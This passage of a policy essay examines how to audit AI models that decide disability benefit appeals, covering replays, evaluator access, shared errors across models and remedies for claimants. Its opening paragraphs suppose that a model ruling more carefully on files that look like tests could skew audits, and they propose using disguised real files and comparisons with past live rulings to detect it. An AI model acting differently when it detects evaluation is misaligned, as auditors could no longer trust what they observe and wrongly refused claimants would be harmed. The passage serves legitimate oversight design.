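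If a benefits model's training included many tests, it might rule more carefully on files that looked like tests, even without any wish to deceive auditors. A neatly typed file about an invented claimant would probably look like a test. Auditors should use real files with the identifying details changed, keep the crooked scans, missing pages and spelling mistakes, and send them through the same intake process as other files.

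Better still, auditors can examine a random sample of rulings the machine has already made, since those cases weren't tests when it decided them. They can then give the machine copies of the same files and compare the results. If it awarded benefits in 48% of 1,000 live appeals but in 55% of the copies, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. An agency could allow this kind of audit today, but nobody can guarantee that a model will never recognise an artificial case.

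An audit needs to cover the whole process for deciding a case, including the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception and sabotage, was writing about AI companies, but the same is true of a benefits office. If the office's scanner loses every second page, even a perfect model will refuse people who should have won.

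### Records and replays

An auditor investigating the woman's refusal needs the file as the machine received it, the model version, the instructions and settings, the written reasoning, the ruling and any later changes by a human. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically once its postponed duties take effect.

The agency must also be able to run the same version again. If a supplier hosts the model and later withdraws it, nobody can repeat the decision. The agency could avoid this by holding its own copy, or by making the supplier keep old versions for as long as people can legally reopen their claims.

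Even an exact copy of the system may give different answers to the same case, so the auditor should run the case perhaps 100 times. If 97 runs end in refusal, the original ruling was typical of the system. If only 55 do, the ruling was close to a coin toss, and the person refused should be entitled to a fresh decision. These duties are feasible now, provided the agency writes them into the contract before it buys the system.

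### An auditor who can publish

AI companies have recently begun giving outside evaluators internal access, and their arrangements suggest what a benefits auditor would need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine.

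A right to publish can still leave readers with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to state its main conclusions, disclose the cuts and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

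OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company names four outside assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI and may explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

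OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

An auditor of benefit decisions shouldn't depend on the agency's goodwill in this way. Legislation could guarantee the auditor access to the logs, the instructions and a working copy of the system, and bar the agency from ending an audit because it disliked the findings. GAO would be a natural choice if it hired people with the right skills, since it answers to Congress rather than the agency and has already compared disability judges.

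The agency also has weaker grounds for secrecy than an AI company, because it has no competitors. Claimants' medical records still need protection, and the auditor should keep some test files private so that the supplier can't train a model to pass them. If the supplier claims that other evidence is a trade secret, a court could inspect it in confidence, much as the EU's Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

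### When every machine makes the same mistake

A refused claimant can hope that the next judge will see her case differently. That hope is much weaker if the same model also decides her appeal.

An agency that offers a second machine as an appeal should have to measure how often it repeats the first one's known errors. Suppose each machine gets 15% of cases wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 2% of cases (0.15 × 0.15). If the second machine repeated 60% of the first one's errors, both would be wrong in 9% (0.15 × 0.6). Buying the second machine from another supplier may help, but models that learned from similar text could still share mistakes.

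The problem can spread beyond one agency. Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, describe a popular hiring algorithm that underrates a particular person, so that every employer using it turns her away. Human employers also make mistakes, but usually different ones, so one of them may still hire her. If one model decided the woman's disability benefit, her injury claim against the warehouse and her private insurance claim, she could lose all three because of one misreading of her scans. No single agency can prevent this, but a government could at least keep a register of which models decide what.

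Cen and Raghavan propose a right to be an exception for people whom a rule doesn't fit. The more harm a decision could do, the more confident the decision-maker must be that the rule fits the person. When the harm is serious, the decision-maker should presume that the rule doesn't fit until shown otherwise. A breach doesn't depend on the result being wrong, because a judge can ask whether the evidence about a defendant justified jailing him without knowing whether he would have come to court. That makes the right unusually suitable for disability claims, where nobody can look up the correct answer.

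More information about the person doesn't always make a decision safer. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical tool that bases its predictions on similar past patients. Adding each patient's height and weight at every age makes the match more precise, but leaves fewer patients who match. Some uncertainty also remains however much information the tool has. A new scan may show what is wrong with the woman's back, but no document can establish how it will feel next year.

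They also observe that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs and can't take account of a new kind of fact. A language model can, so it will often treat her more individually than a risk score would. It is harder to know how far to trust its ruling on someone with her condition. Before refusing her, the agency could check for warning signs, such as a diagnosis that testing didn't cover or different rulings when the model is rerun on her case. It could then ask for more evidence or send her to a judge.

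This would catch only some of the exceptions. Cen and Raghavan explain that exceptions aren't always people with rare characteristics. A model may be too simple for the pattern it has to learn, or may have been trained on a population unlike the one it now serves, or the file may leave out the fact that matters. Some of the people it fails will look ordinary, so the agency should keep appeals open to claimants whose files trigger no warning. The right also helps less in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, where any ruling harms one of them and caution favours neither side.

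### Who pays, and what the claimant gets

The woman can't be expected to find out whether a lost page, a bad instruction or the model caused her refusal. The agency should answer to her for all three, then recover its losses from the supplier if, for instance, the supplier changed the model without telling anyone. Claimants in Michigan found that suing individual officials is much less promising, but in 2022 the state's Supreme Court decided in Grant Bauserman's case that people could seek money from the state itself for violations of the state constitution.

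The agency shouldn't necessarily owe damages for every mistake. When a judge wrongly refuses a claim and an appeal succeeds, the claimant normally gets the unpaid benefit and nothing for the distress. It would be odd to treat her better because a machine made an equally excusable error. Damages make more sense when the agency broke one of its duties, for example by using an untested version of the system.

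What she should get besides money depends on what went wrong. If the scanner dropped a page, running the complete file again may be enough. But a rerun won't fix a fault built into the model. Claimants also shouldn't be able to keep requesting reruns until they win. If the machine would award the benefit in 40% of runs on her file, three attempts would give her a 78% chance of at least one award. The agency should set the number of runs beforehand and follow the majority.

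A different machine is a reasonable remedy for a fault found in only one model, if tests show that the replacement doesn't share it. A person should decide the woman's case instead when the dispute is about whether to believe her, when she seems to be an exception, or when the stated reason fails a test.

Some breaches will come from duties that nobody can fully meet yet, such as proving that a language model's reasons are complete. Ordering compliance would be useless in these cases, but a court or legislature could restrict what the machine decides alone. It might let the machine award benefits but require a judge to confirm any refusal that depends on how much pain a claimant is in. Some mistaken awards would go unnoticed, and some claimants would still have to wait for a judge, though the queue would be shorter.

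A faulty instruction or model version can affect many claims, so correcting one isn't enough. Suppose the woman proves that the model rejected her account of her pain because of the unlawful instruction about scans. The agency could use its logs to identify everyone refused under that instruction, and it should have to reopen all those claims without waiting for people to apply, as Australia did with its averaged debts. Reopening could also uncover people who received money by mistake and may have spent it on rent. American law already lets the agency waive repayment for some people who weren't at fault, and a machine's mistake would be a good reason to use that power generously.
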